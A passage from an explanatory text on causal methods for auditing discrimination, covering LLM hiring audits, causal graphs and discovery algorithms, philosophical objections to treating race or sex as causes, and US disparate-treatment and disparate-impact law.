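The models in PopResume date from 2023 to 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name, and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. This test measures only the path from the name to the decision, and it needs no causal graph because the experimenters set the name themselves.

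GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, invited candidates with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. The reversal after 2023 rests on a single early model, but the thirteen later models are fairly strong evidence that newer models don't favour White names in this particular test. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also reports that 29 models favoured female and Black candidates, though they penalised disabled ones.

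The direction of bias can depend on the job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models favoured non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language and disadvantaged them when it stressed cultural fit. An audit that mixes both kinds of advertisement could find no average effect. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the effects of an audit's design are about as large as those of demographic bias.

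Name-swapping experiments give stronger evidence about the effect of names than PopResume does, but they cannot show how much of a gap comes from qualifications. Estimating that requires data or assumptions about how qualifications differ between groups. Gao and colleagues also turned off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, and an employer might leave it on.

### Oxygen readings in intensive care

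In hospitals, the suspect path can run through a device. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen, but it tends to read too high on dark skin, so a dangerously low level can look safe. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, measured how this path affects the use of mechanical ventilators, using 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston.

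Let Y be the treatment, V the oxygen readings and W other measurements after admission, such as laboratory results. With 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients, the effect is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, W(1), V(0, W(1)))]

The second term imagines Black patients who keep their other measurements but have the oxygen readings they would have had if White.

The path made little difference to whether patients received ventilation, lowering Black patients' rate by 0.2 percentage points in the national data and 0.5 in Boston. It had more effect on how long ventilation lasted, adding 2.3 hours in the national data and 7.4 in Boston. When the researchers ignored the other measurements, as some earlier work had done, the estimated effect could grow or change sign.

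These figures do not isolate the device's error, because V includes the oximeter reading, a more accurate blood test, and the difference between them. The path therefore also carries any real difference in patients' oxygen levels. The study also covers only patients who had the blood test. If a falsely reassuring oximeter reading led staff not to order one, the patients the device harmed most may be missing from the data.

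Zhang, Jung and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, use a *doubly robust* estimator, which combines models of the outcome with models of group membership. Its error depends on the product of the errors in paired models, so an accurate model can compensate for an inaccurate one in the same pair. The estimator does not protect against a wrong graph. If an unrecorded illness affects both the oxygen readings and the other measurements, the data no longer determine the effect.

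### Replacing an expert's graph with a learned one

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, tested how much audit results depend on the graph. They studied how sex affects the risk of death in records of 299 heart-failure patients, using one graph from a medical expert and another from FCI, an algorithm that infers graphs from data.

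| Effect of sex on death | Expert's graph | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Indirect | −4.5 points | +5.0 points |

Both effects changed sign. The learned graph contained only 7 of the expert's 27 links, along with 4 that the expert had not drawn. As a result, only ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, remained a mediator. The other variables became background variables, so their contributions moved from the indirect part of the gap to the spurious part.

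The sign changes are very weak evidence about sex and heart failure. Under the expert's graph, the standard deviations of both effects exceeded 39 points, and neither direct estimate differed clearly from zero. The standard deviations were below 10 points under the learned graph, but that does not make it the better graph. A patient's sex precedes every clinical measurement, so most of these variables are easier to defend as possible effects of sex than as background. However, the expert's graph is not a reliable standard, because it reflects one person's judgement and contains loops, which the method does not allow.

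### What discovery algorithms can recover

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three algorithms, PC, GES and FCI, on the Adult census data. PC tests for independence between variables, and Zhang, Wu and Wu had used it on the same data in 2016. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. FCI uses tests like PC's but allows for hidden common causes, so it leaves the direction of many arrows undecided.

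For sex, PC found a direct arrow to salary and several indirect paths. GES also found a direct path, but FCI was inconclusive. For race, GES found no directed path to salary, and FCI was again inconclusive. In the 2016 analysis, which used simplified data and a partly fixed order of variables, PC identified race as a direct cause of income. Depending on the algorithm and its settings, an analyst could therefore report that race affects income, that no directed path exists, or that the data are inconclusive.

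More data would not remove all of this disagreement. The chain education → occupation → salary implies the same independences as the chain with both arrows reversed. Algorithms need further assumptions to choose between such graphs, and they do not all make the same ones. Background knowledge often helps more. For example, it rules out an arrow from salary to age, because a person's salary cannot change their age.

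To find out which algorithms are right, researchers need data from a known graph. In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano (2025) created such data, modeled on the Adult dataset, with 28 arrows, measurement noise and a hidden cause. The graph included direct arrows from sex and race to income. Four algorithms that rely on the data alone, including PC and GES, missed both arrows. GES still came fairly close to the correct overall measure of bias, but mostly through paths that aren't in the true graph.

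### Graphs proposed by language models

A language model can propose a graph from the variables' names and descriptions, using general knowledge that is not in the data. In Zanna and Sano's test, two simple methods of this kind added a false direct arrow from age to income. Their own method, which combines a language model's answers with statistical evidence, found both true direct arrows without adding the false one. But they chose its settings by comparing its output with the true graph, which an auditor of real decisions does not have.

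Even a graph that is accurate overall can miss the path that matters. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini for graphs of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease. In the reference graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume, and the estimated effect is −0.57. They questioned the model in three ways, five times each, and 12 of the 15 resulting graphs led to the wrong conclusion about sex. Eleven showed no clear effect, and one showed an effect in the opposite direction.

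The most accurate prompting method had the model propose several complete graphs, merge them and then revise the result, but it did not recover the effect in any of its five runs. In four of them, the final graph had no arrows leaving sex, often because the model had deleted them when asked to remove weakly justified links. The arrow from sex to brain volume is only one of the 19 correct arrows, so omitting it barely lowers the accuracy score but removes the entire effect. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better. An auditor should still check the arrows that leave the protected attribute before trusting a result of zero.

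### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

If an auditor cannot rule out a hidden cause, a *sensitivity analysis* can show how strong that cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In a credit example, the graph has a direct path from A to the score and a path through education, and A raises education by 0.5. An analyst regresses the score on A and education and finds coefficients of 0.10 and 0.60. The direct effect appears to be 0.10, and the effect through education appears to be 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.30.

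Now suppose that family wealth raises both education and the score but is unrelated to A. The regression credits education with some of wealth's influence. It also understates the direct effect, because among people with the same education, those with A = 1 tend to come from less wealthy families. If wealth inflates education's coefficient by δ, then

true direct effect = 0.10 + 0.5δ

true effect through education = 0.30 − 0.5δ

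| δ | Direct effect | Effect through education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| +0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The hidden cause changes how the total effect divides between direct and indirect effects, but not the total itself. The direct effect would be zero only if the hidden cause raised education and lowered the score, or the reverse, strongly enough that education's true coefficient was 0.80. If nobody can name such a cause, the finding of direct discrimination is fairly secure, but the size of the direct effect remains uncertain.

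Outside linear models, software can search for the limits. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, draw the suspected problem into a causal graph, set a limit on its strength, add any other assumptions, and compute the smallest and largest values that a fairness measure could have. They apply this to measures such as statistical parity rather than to path-specific effects, and to three problems with data:

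- the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one, as when biased performance reviews stand in for the quality of employees
- outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision selected
- another policy of the institution affects the outcome, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default

All of the 14 datasets, which are commonly used to test fairness methods, had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. The problems affected statistical parity least and predictive parity most. For some measures, realistic problems produced ranges too wide to be useful. In 2024, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel developed a method for cases where hidden common causes affect causal measures of fairness.

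An audit's conclusion can hold up when there is a hidden cause but change when one arrow is missing from the graph. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated 10,000 credit applicants and a lender that discriminated directly against women. They measured the share of applicants whose decision would change if their sex changed along the barred paths only. With the correct graph, this share was 43%. When they added a hidden cause and increased its strength, the lower limit of the estimate stayed at about 21% or above, well over their 5% threshold. When they left the direct arrow out of the graph, the measured share fell to 1.2%. Adding an unnecessary arrow raised it only slightly, from 43% to 44.5%.

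An auditor who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the graph should therefore include it and use the data to test whether it carries any influence. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that institutions publish their graph before they use a model, with a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. This would stop a lender from choosing a convenient graph after a complaint, but the lender could still leave out the direct arrow from the start, so someone outside the institution would have to check the graph.

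### Recording the assumptions

Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a *Causal Card* to accompany any causal claim about fairness. Auditors often state their assumptions in a technical report, but these can disappear by the time managers or regulators read a summary. "The algorithm found no path from race to salary" easily becomes "race does not affect salary". A card has six parts:

1. the decision and the exact claim
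2. the graph or graphs, and where they came from
3. important assumptions and omissions
4. whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives
5. the status of the claim: stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
6. what the institution will do in response

The status applies to a single claim, not the whole graph. Zanna and colleagues mark the claim about paths from protected attributes to salary as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" on their example card for the Adult data. They note that the data do not record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education. A card for PopResume could likewise separate the well-supported findings about photos from the doubtful direct effects in text-only résumés, and list the coarse name categories as an assumption.

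Nobody has yet tested whether the cards change what institutions do. The cards also depend on which alternatives count as plausible, and Zanna and colleagues give no general rule for deciding that. Agreement among algorithms is not enough to call a claim stable. In the test with a known graph, all four data-driven algorithms wrongly found that sex and race had no direct effect on income. Zanna and colleagues also warn that institutions may stress uncertainty when it gives them a reason to delay a remedy. An institution allowed to choose its own alternatives can create enough disagreement to make almost any unwelcome finding look unresolved.

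## Can sex or race be a single cause in a graph?

Every graph so far has one point for sex or race, with arrows leading from it to departments, postcodes, test scores and decisions. An analyst can dispute any of those arrows and still accept the point itself. Some statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars do not accept it, because they doubt that anyone can change a person's sex or race separately from its supposed effects, even in imagination. If they are right, better data will not show how much of a gap is due to sex or race itself, because that question has no clear meaning.

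### No causation without manipulation

The older form of this doubt comes from the statistical framework associated with Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, in which a cause is something that an experimenter could at least in principle do to a person, such as giving them a drug. Their slogan was "no causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, explains why race fails this test. Nobody can change a job applicant's race just before an interview. Race has also influenced the applicant's life since birth, so schooling, speech and address may all be among its results. She compares the problem to asking how Washington's Metro ridership would have changed if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017, because much of the preceding campaign would also have had to go differently.

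Race could still be a cause even if researchers can't manipulate it in practice. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, yet everyone understands what that experiment would involve. He thinks the relevant question is whether it makes sense to vary race independently of a person's other properties. Even a manipulation that made sense might answer the wrong question. An applicant whose race had been changed before birth would probably have led a different life and never applied for the job.

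### The constitutive objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, base their objection on what sex is, rather than on what experimenters can do. They begin with *modularity*, the assumption that an analyst can change one mechanism in a graph without changing the others. To separate direct from indirect effects in the Berkeley admissions case, the analyst enters "man" in the equation for department and "woman" in the equation for admission, or the reverse. This makes sense only if the two mechanisms are distinct.

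They then distinguish causes from constituents. A cause comes before its effect and exists separately from it, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. Constituents make a thing what it is, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as their test case. An analyst might draw arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection, and believing in papal infallibility. Under modularity, the analyst could then replace Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue for every Catholic, while "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects. They think this is absurd because these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is.

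They take the same view of sex. On a *constructivist* account, a social category consists of the practices and shared beliefs that people have built around certain bodily traits. One such belief is that mathematics is, in their phrase, "a male-y thing". The tendency of men and women to apply to different departments is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. Drawing this tendency as an effect of sex assumes a rival theory, in which sex is a bodily trait that exists before the social patterns it produces.

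To defend the constructivist account, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it lacks the particular wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it, rejecting them would become the same kind of discrimination. The direct arrow from sex is therefore objectionable because of the social patterns that the graph shows as separate effects of sex.

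The earlobe case is convincing about why sex discrimination is a serious wrong, but less so about what sex consists of. A trait can deserve protection because of its effects even if those effects are not part of the trait. Lung cancer, for example, is a reason to regulate smoking but is not part of smoking. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's conclusion depends on a full defence of constructivism, which they acknowledge is beyond the scope of their paper.

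### Department choice without a mediator

If they are right, holding department fixed in the Berkeley comparison means holding part of sex itself fixed, rather than one of its consequences. The admission rates stay the same, but the gap between them no longer measures "sex alone". It is the gap between men and women whom the analyst has judged to deserve equal treatment because they applied to the same department, and the analyst cannot derive that judgement from the block-set rule.

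The objection is more serious for the hypothetical admission rates. The earlier calculation that women would have had an admission rate of 51.5% if they had applied where men did assumes that each department would still have treated women as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that if men and women applied to mathematics in equal numbers, mathematics would no longer be a masculine field, and being a woman would mean something different to the committee. That is a good reason not to use the figure to predict the results of a reform.

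This objection is a weaker reason to reject the calculation altogether, because the analyst can imagine changing one application at a time. If one woman sends her form to another department and everyone else applies as before, the social meaning of mathematics stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann anticipate this reply with the example of Clara, a Catholic who rejects the Pope. They accept that such people exist but say researchers study them only to learn about the category. A rejected applicant, however, may just want to know how this committee treated women like her.

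### Identical credentials with different meanings

Kohler-Hausmann's earlier article takes its title from a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes out in New York. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. The sketch resembles an *audit study*, in which researchers send out matched applicants or applications that differ only in their signs of race. Social scientists often regard such studies as the best way to isolate the effect of race.

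Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can reveal discrimination but denies that they isolate race. Suppose a Black and a white applicant each list a high-school diploma. In many American cities, segregation has left Black neighbourhoods with worse schools on average, so an employer may interpret the two diplomas differently. The researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known white school, but that would make him unusual in another way. No choice of credentials is neutral, because race affects what credentials mean. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) notes that, on this view, to ask how an otherwise identical employee of another race would have fared is to mistake race for skin type.

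Her alternative starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a *thick ethical concept*, a term that both describes and evaluates, such as "coward". She defines discrimination as a practice that acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. On her account, an audit study is persuasive because most people already believe that applicants with the credentials used in the study deserve the same response, whatever their race. She deliberately leaves open what the categories consist of and which treatment of them is just, so her definition cannot yet decide a disputed case.

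Counting more paths does not answer the objection because, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes, path-specific methods still switch race between white and Black at the top of a diagram and follow the change down. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore propose *constitutive diagrams*, which would show the practices and beliefs that make up a category. A diagram for Berkeley might include the advice girls receive at school and what professors expect of female students. The analyst would ask how changing one of these elements would change what it means to be a woman. The proposal is only a sketch, with no counterpart to d-separation or to the formulas for direct and indirect effects, so an analyst cannot yet use it to estimate anything.

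### Perceived race

The most widely accepted reply is James Greiner and Donald Rubin's 2011 proposal to treat the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race as the cause, and the decision-maker as the person exposed to it. An experimenter can manipulate that perception by changing a name on a form, without having to change the applicant. The perception also begins at a definite moment, so the analyst can control for anything settled before then but must not control for what came later.

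A 2015 case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, shows why the moment when an official perceives someone's ethnicity matters. The government's expert analysed 20,059 forms that deputies had filled in after stops, to see whether Latino drivers fared worse. The judge objected that the analysis left out differences such as how drivers behaved towards the deputy. But deputies had usually seen the driver before that behaviour, so their accounts of it, like the "furtive movements" on New York's forms, might reflect the driver's ethnicity. Greiner and Rubin's approach would therefore not control for those accounts.

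The perceived-race reply works well for the direct arrow and for any path that starts when the decision-maker notices a name, a face or an accent. It can also work for an address, if a lender uses the address to guess an applicant's race. But it leaves out any effects of race that occur before the decision-maker perceives it. Greiner and Rubin write that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". At Berkeley, a committee's perception of an applicant's sex cannot explain why she chose that department, so this approach leaves out the indirect effect of sex through department.

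This loss is a problem for research on path-specific fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the general effect of race is hard to define, and they suggest using perceived race instead in some cases. But in their admissions example, race affects schooling and test scores before the college sees the application, so the college's perception of race can't cause those effects. Weinberger mentions that the approach could be extended to earlier discriminators, such as teachers, who also perceived the applicant's race. An analyst could add a separate perception variable for each of them, but would need records of decisions going back to the applicant's childhood.

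In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race cannot be isolated even at the moment someone perceives it. People who see a typically Black name also form beliefs about the person's income and criminal record. In one experiment, participants were more likely to consider a push violent when the person pushing was Black. On this account, perceiving race changes how the decision-maker understands the rest of the file.

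Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this argument to a study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their files showed similar charges and arrest records. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging, and treated police discrimination as a separate matter. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the two can be separated, because years of unequal policing helped form what prosecutors perceive when they perceive race. A clean record also means something different for someone whose group faces a higher risk of arrest. If prosecutors took that into account and charged Black people less often than white people with the same record, the gap would count as discrimination only if one thinks prosecutors should ignore the difference in risk.

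This criticism does not undermine the imagined change to the prosecutor's file, because the change's effect on charging rates is well defined, whatever beliefs the word for race evokes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves say that discrimination can be tested empirically. They object to inferring "there was no discrimination" from "race made no difference to similar files" without defending the features chosen to make the files similar.

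### Components and signals

Another option is to imagine changing something associated with race, rather than race itself. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed in 2014 that the race coefficient in a health study could describe the inequality that would remain if Black people had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood income, education and similar resources as white people. In the Berkeley example, the same kind of change would give women the men's distribution of departments, as the natural indirect effect does.

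Unlike the perceived-race approach, this one can assess influences that precede the decision, because the analyst can equalise schooling or childhood income as easily as department. It no longer claims that race or sex caused the differences in those things, and the gap that remains after equalising them may or may not reflect discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann again objects that being Black might not have the same relation to health in a society that had equalised resources so radically. This objection is stronger for larger changes, so it applies much less to a forecast about a small scholarship scheme than to one about a whole society.

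Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", including names, dialects and neighbourhoods, some of which an experimenter can change. Weinberger objects that this does not explain why experimenters change a name in one particular way. Before Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out résumés with different names, they checked birth records and then surveyed people about which names sounded Black. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately Black names, because respondents did not recognise them as such and a name was useful to the experiment only as a signal of race.

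In Weinberger's analysis, the experimenter gives the signal the value it would have had if the person had belonged to the other group. He tests this on a society that Kohler-Hausmann invented, where Royals wear purple capes and others must step off the pavement for them. If an experimenter puts a cape on a commoner and people step aside, the test shows that they treat Royals differently, even though capes do not explain why Royals have privileges. Similarly, a buyer will pay less for a genuine painting that the seller lists as a forgery, even though the label does not change the painting and society decides how much authenticity is worth. Weinberger concludes that race can be a social construct without being identical to its signals.

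Researchers can also study a signal that they don't create themselves. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that darkness prevents police from seeing a driver's race. If Black drivers make up a larger share of stops in daylight than in darkness, that suggests that police are using race. Drivers' apparent race stays the same in this design, but police can see it only by day.

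Signals cover roughly the same paths as perceived race, namely the paths by which a person or institution detects group membership. Weinberger's approach has the advantage of keeping race in the graph, so the analyst can see the path through qualifications and say that it lies outside the test. Changing a name still does not measure that path, and he treats redlining as a harder case that his analysis does not settle. His view may also imply that an employer who rejects a white applicant after mistaking him for Black has not racially discriminated against him, which he admits is controversial.

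### The graph as an accounting device

An analyst can also use a graph without deciding what sex is. The "sex" node then records only which group a person belongs to, and the analyst uses the paths to divide the gap between the groups into portions. This reading keeps every recorded path, including those that operate before anyone perceives the person's sex. But it can't support the claim that an applicant would have fared differently if she had been a man, which a complaint of direct discrimination usually makes.

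The other arrows still need a causal meaning. If the whole graph were only accounting, an analyst would have no reason to leave out whether an applicant later enrolled, or to worry about hidden ability. The accounting reading therefore removes the causal claim about sex but keeps all the claims about how departments and committees work.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers a more ambitious solution that accepts the constructivist premise. It compares race to a colour. If a bird that has learned to peck at anything red sees a crimson object, it pecks both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Red and crimson can each appear in a separate graph, with a rule that matches shades to colours, but they do not belong in the same graph as cause and effect. In the same way, race can be a cause in one graph while names, schools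 and ancestry, which partly constitute it, are causes in a more detailed one. Modularity has to hold only within each graph.

The summary is accurate if the different ways of changing race have similar effects. If they don't, no single number describes the effect of race. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé, for example, may have a different effect from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues regard whether the effects are similar as largely an empirical question. The Berkeley data suggest that the effects of sex and department differ. If the three-arrow graph is right, moving an application from department F to department A raised its chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, while changing the applicant's sex within a department usually changed it by five points or less. A single combined cause would hide this difference, so an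 analyst has good reason to keep sex and department separate in the detailed graph, even if department choice is part of what sex is socially.

The same framework lets us state precisely the question that constitutive diagrams are meant to raise. Mossé and colleagues distinguish the question of whether a person would have been treated better if her race had been different from the question of whether she would have been treated better if race itself had been constituted differently. For a woman rejected by Berkeley, the second question, asked about sex, concerns a world in which nobody thinks of mathematics as a subject for men. It covers everything that happened before the committee saw her application, but admissions records contain no data from such a world.

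They also show that an analyst can hold something fixed without denying that it belongs to the category. Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés attend the same job interviews, both wearing skirts and make-up. They differ only in gender, but the test compares a conventional woman with an unconventional man. If the man wears a suit instead, the test compares two conventional applicants whose clothes differ. Both experiments are possible and may produce a gap, but the researcher has to decide which pair of applicants should be treated equally before either gap can count as evidence of discrimination.

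## Which pathways discrimination law permits

In the United States, the main statute on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employees can sue under it for *disparate treatment*, where an employer treats someone worse because of a protected attribute, or *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. In real cases, disparate treatment does not always correspond to the direct arrow in a causal graph, nor disparate impact to the indirect paths.

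### Disparate treatment and the direct arrow

Courts generally read "because of" to require *but-for* causation, meaning that the decision would have been different if the person's protected attribute had been different. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court used this test to hold that an employer violates Title VII by firing someone for being gay or transgender. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion compares two employees who are attracted to men, one a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires the man for this attraction but not the woman, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing.

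The answer depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, compared a gay man with a lesbian, and an employer who fires both treats the two sexes alike. The employer's policy has this graph:

sex → gay → dismissal

attraction to men → gay → dismissal

Being gay is the only direct cause of dismissal, so under the block-set method, which would hold it fixed, the employer would not count as directly discriminating. The majority reached the opposite conclusion, partly because nobody can explain what being gay means without referring to sex. Gorsuch also gave a simpler example, in which an employer asks applicants to tick a box if they are Black or Catholic, then rejects everyone who ticks it. He thought this plainly unlawful, even though the employer never learns anyone's race and race affects the decision only through the box.

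Disparate treatment therefore covers some paths that run through a mediator, at least when the mediator is partly defined by the protected attribute. Courts and legislatures choose how far this extends, and they have treated the same path, from sex through pregnancy to the decision, differently. In General Electric v. Gilbert (1976), the Supreme Court held that an employer's disability insurance could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex. Congress disagreed and amended Title VII two years later. In Dekker (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination.

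Disparate treatment also depends on intent, which a causal graph may not capture. One lender may avoid certain postcodes because many borrowers there default, and another because it does not want Black customers. The two can have identical graphs and approval rates, but only the second has engaged in disparate treatment. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court distinguished acting because of a policy's effect on a group from acting merely in spite of it. An analyst could add the lender's motive to the graph as a variable, but loan records seldom contain it.

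But-for causation also concerns a single person, while most path-specific effects are averages. An employee does not always have to prove but-for causation, because since 1991 Title VII has also let employees win by showing that a protected attribute was a "motivating factor". They can win this way even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway, though the remedies are then limited. In that situation, changing the employee's sex in the graph would not change the decision.

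An employer can't defend disparate treatment by showing that it is good for business. The statute makes a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular religion, sex or national origin, but none for race. A direct arrow from sex is therefore occasionally lawful, while one from race never is, even if the two graphs look similar.

### A practice as the cause

Disparate impact doctrine began with Griggs v. Duke Power, in which the Supreme Court struck down the company's diploma and intelligence test requirements. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse requirements that worked as "built-in headwinds" for Black employees.

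Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's lawyers set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The employee shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
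3. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The cause in the first step is the practice, not race or sex. Let D(h) be the gap in selection rates under the employer's selection rule h, and let h₀ be the same rule without the disputed practice. Then

impact of the practice = D(h) − D(h₀)

An analyst can work out the effect of a diploma requirement without imagining a change in anyone's race, because employers can add or drop the requirement. The objection that race is not a single cause therefore has little force here.

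The first step also does not depend on why the groups differ. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, made an early attempt to match legal concepts with a causal network. They consider a bank that denies loans to people with low incomes. They call the resulting association between sex and loan denial spurious if being female is merely correlated with low income, but want to detect it as discrimination if being female causes low income. Disparate-impact law does not make this distinction. In Griggs, the Court did not have to decide whether race had caused the shortage of diplomas among Black employees or whether both had some older cause. The part of a gap that analysts call spurious can therefore count toward a disparate-impact claim.

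The employee does have to identify the practice that caused the disparity. Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly non-white and whose other employees were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance was not enough to start a claim, because employers might otherwise adopt racial quotas. The employees had to show which of the company's hiring practices had created the imbalance. The Court also left them with the burden of persuasion on business justification, but Congress shifted that burden to employers in 1991.

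In Inclusive Communities, a 2015 housing case, the Court referred to a "robust causality" requirement for linking a practice to a disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel takes this to mean that the practice itself, not external factors, must have caused the disparity. That distinction is hard to apply when a practice and an external factor jointly cause a disparity. In the earlier diploma example, the diploma requirement left Black employees 20 points behind in promotions. Either dropping the requirement or equalizing schooling would remove the gap. The requirement and unequal schooling are therefore each a but-for cause of all 20 points, and there is no correct way to divide the points between them. If unequal schooling were enough to excuse an employer, the plaintiffs in Griggs would probably have lost.

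### Business necessity and the alternatives

Causal analysts often represent a business-necessity defence by exempting the influence of a set of variables. The statutory test, however, compares a particular use of a variable in a particular job with what the employer could do instead. For example, a hypothetical company hiring bookkeepers could require a degree or, at the same cost, set a short bookkeeping test.

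| Practice | White applicants who qualify | Black applicants who qualify | Gap | Qualifiers who would do the job well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree requirement | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 80% |
| Bookkeeping test | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 80% |

The company uses the degree requirement. An analyst who labels education as a resolving variable will find no impermissible influence, since all of the gap runs through education. Yet the company could lose the lawsuit if it refuses to switch to the test, even though education is relevant to bookkeeping. The employee's argument in the third step is that some available rule h′ satisfies

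V(h′) ≥ V(h) and |D(h′)| < |D(h)|

where V is how well a rule serves the employer's legitimate needs, including cost. A path-specific effect describes only the rule in use, h, so it can't establish either inequality. Bonchi and colleagues' "genuine requirement" has the same limitation if an analyst treats it as a complete defence.

The second step leaves room for dispute about how strong the employer's reason must be. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which require employers to validate any selection procedure that has an adverse impact. The employer can show that scores predict important elements of work behaviour, that the test samples important parts of the job, or that it measures characteristics important for doing the job. In graph terms,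 the first kind of evidence concerns the association between the mediator and job performance, which an analyst of past hiring decisions may never have examined.

The Office of Legal Counsel considers this far too demanding. In its view, a practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are job-related. The presumption about graduation requirements is hard to reconcile with Griggs, where the Supreme Court rejected such a requirement. The Office answers that Griggs involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court based its decision on the consequences of the requirements and accepted that there was no discriminatory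 intent, even though that history makes the company's motives look suspicious.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The third step is especially important for algorithms, because many models can be about equally accurate and still treat groups differently. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies this set of models, called the *Rashomon set*. Some legal scholars argue that companies should have to search it for a less discriminatory model before using the one they have.

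An example shows why the search might succeed. Suppose that 500 women and 500 men apply for loans, and that the most accurate model approves everyone whose chance of repaying is over 50%. It rejects 100 women who each have a 48% chance. On average, 52 of them would default and 48 would repay, so approving all 100 would result in four fewer correct predictions. The model's accuracy across the 1,000 applicants would fall by only 0.4 percentage points, while women's approval rate would rise by 20 percentage points.

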